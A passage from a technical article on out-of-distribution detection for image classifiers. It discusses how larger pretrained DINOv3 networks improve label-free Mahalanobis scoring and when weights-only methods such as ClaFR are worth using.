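Label-free detection can work much better with larger pretrained networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a single average and covariance for all familiar images, so it needs no class labels. It tests this on three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The average near-OOD AUROC was 70.7% with the small network, 79.7% with the medium one and 88.7% with the large one.

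The 88.7% isn't directly comparable with ActSub's 84.24%, which came from a smaller network and all 1,000 classes. But the 18-point improvement within the experiment came from the network alone, since the scoring formula stayed the same. Barkley and colleagues also tested a more complex detector that trains a small model on the features. The gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small network to 0.5 with the large one.

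Pretraining on varied images doesn't by itself solve every near-OOD problem. The small version of DINOv2 has a false-alarm rate of 81.21% on unknown classes from a familiar domain, though a larger version might do better. A user may also be unable to choose the classifier. Running a second network alongside it is possible, but requires another pass for every image.

### When weights-only scoring is worth using

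Weights-only scoring makes most sense when someone downloads a classifier without its training data. The user still needs some familiar images to set a threshold, and with enough of them could fit a detector to them instead. CORE, which compares features along class-specific directions, needed only about 13 images per class. Barkley and colleagues' version of Mahalanobis distance doesn't require labels. Because 1,000 images can't determine a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features, it adds a small constant to the variance in every direction. Using only weights is therefore most justified when familiar images are very scarce.

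Privacy is another possible reason. A hospital might publish a classifier but refuse to release patients' images or stored feature vectors. Class averages reveal less than individual vectors, but the average of a class with very few patients could still be sensitive. A score computed from the published weights doesn't require the hospital to release any more data.

Speed and low memory use are weaker arguments for ClaFR. It is much faster than searching through stored training features, but so are most fitted detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found that PRISM added less than 1% to a ResNet-50's processing time in batches of at least 16 images. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, Mahalanobis distance needs about 25 megabytes for its averages and covariance matrix, roughly twice as much as ClaFR. That difference could matter on a very small device, but rarely on a server.

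Plain energy and softmax confidence have the same advantages and don't require an SVD, so a user should check that a weight-based method beats them on the network they plan to use. A few hundred public images that contain none of the known classes are enough to reveal a failure as severe as RankFeat's on ResNet-50. But if those images are obviously different from images of the known classes, the check is weak evidence of how well the method detects near-OOD inputs.
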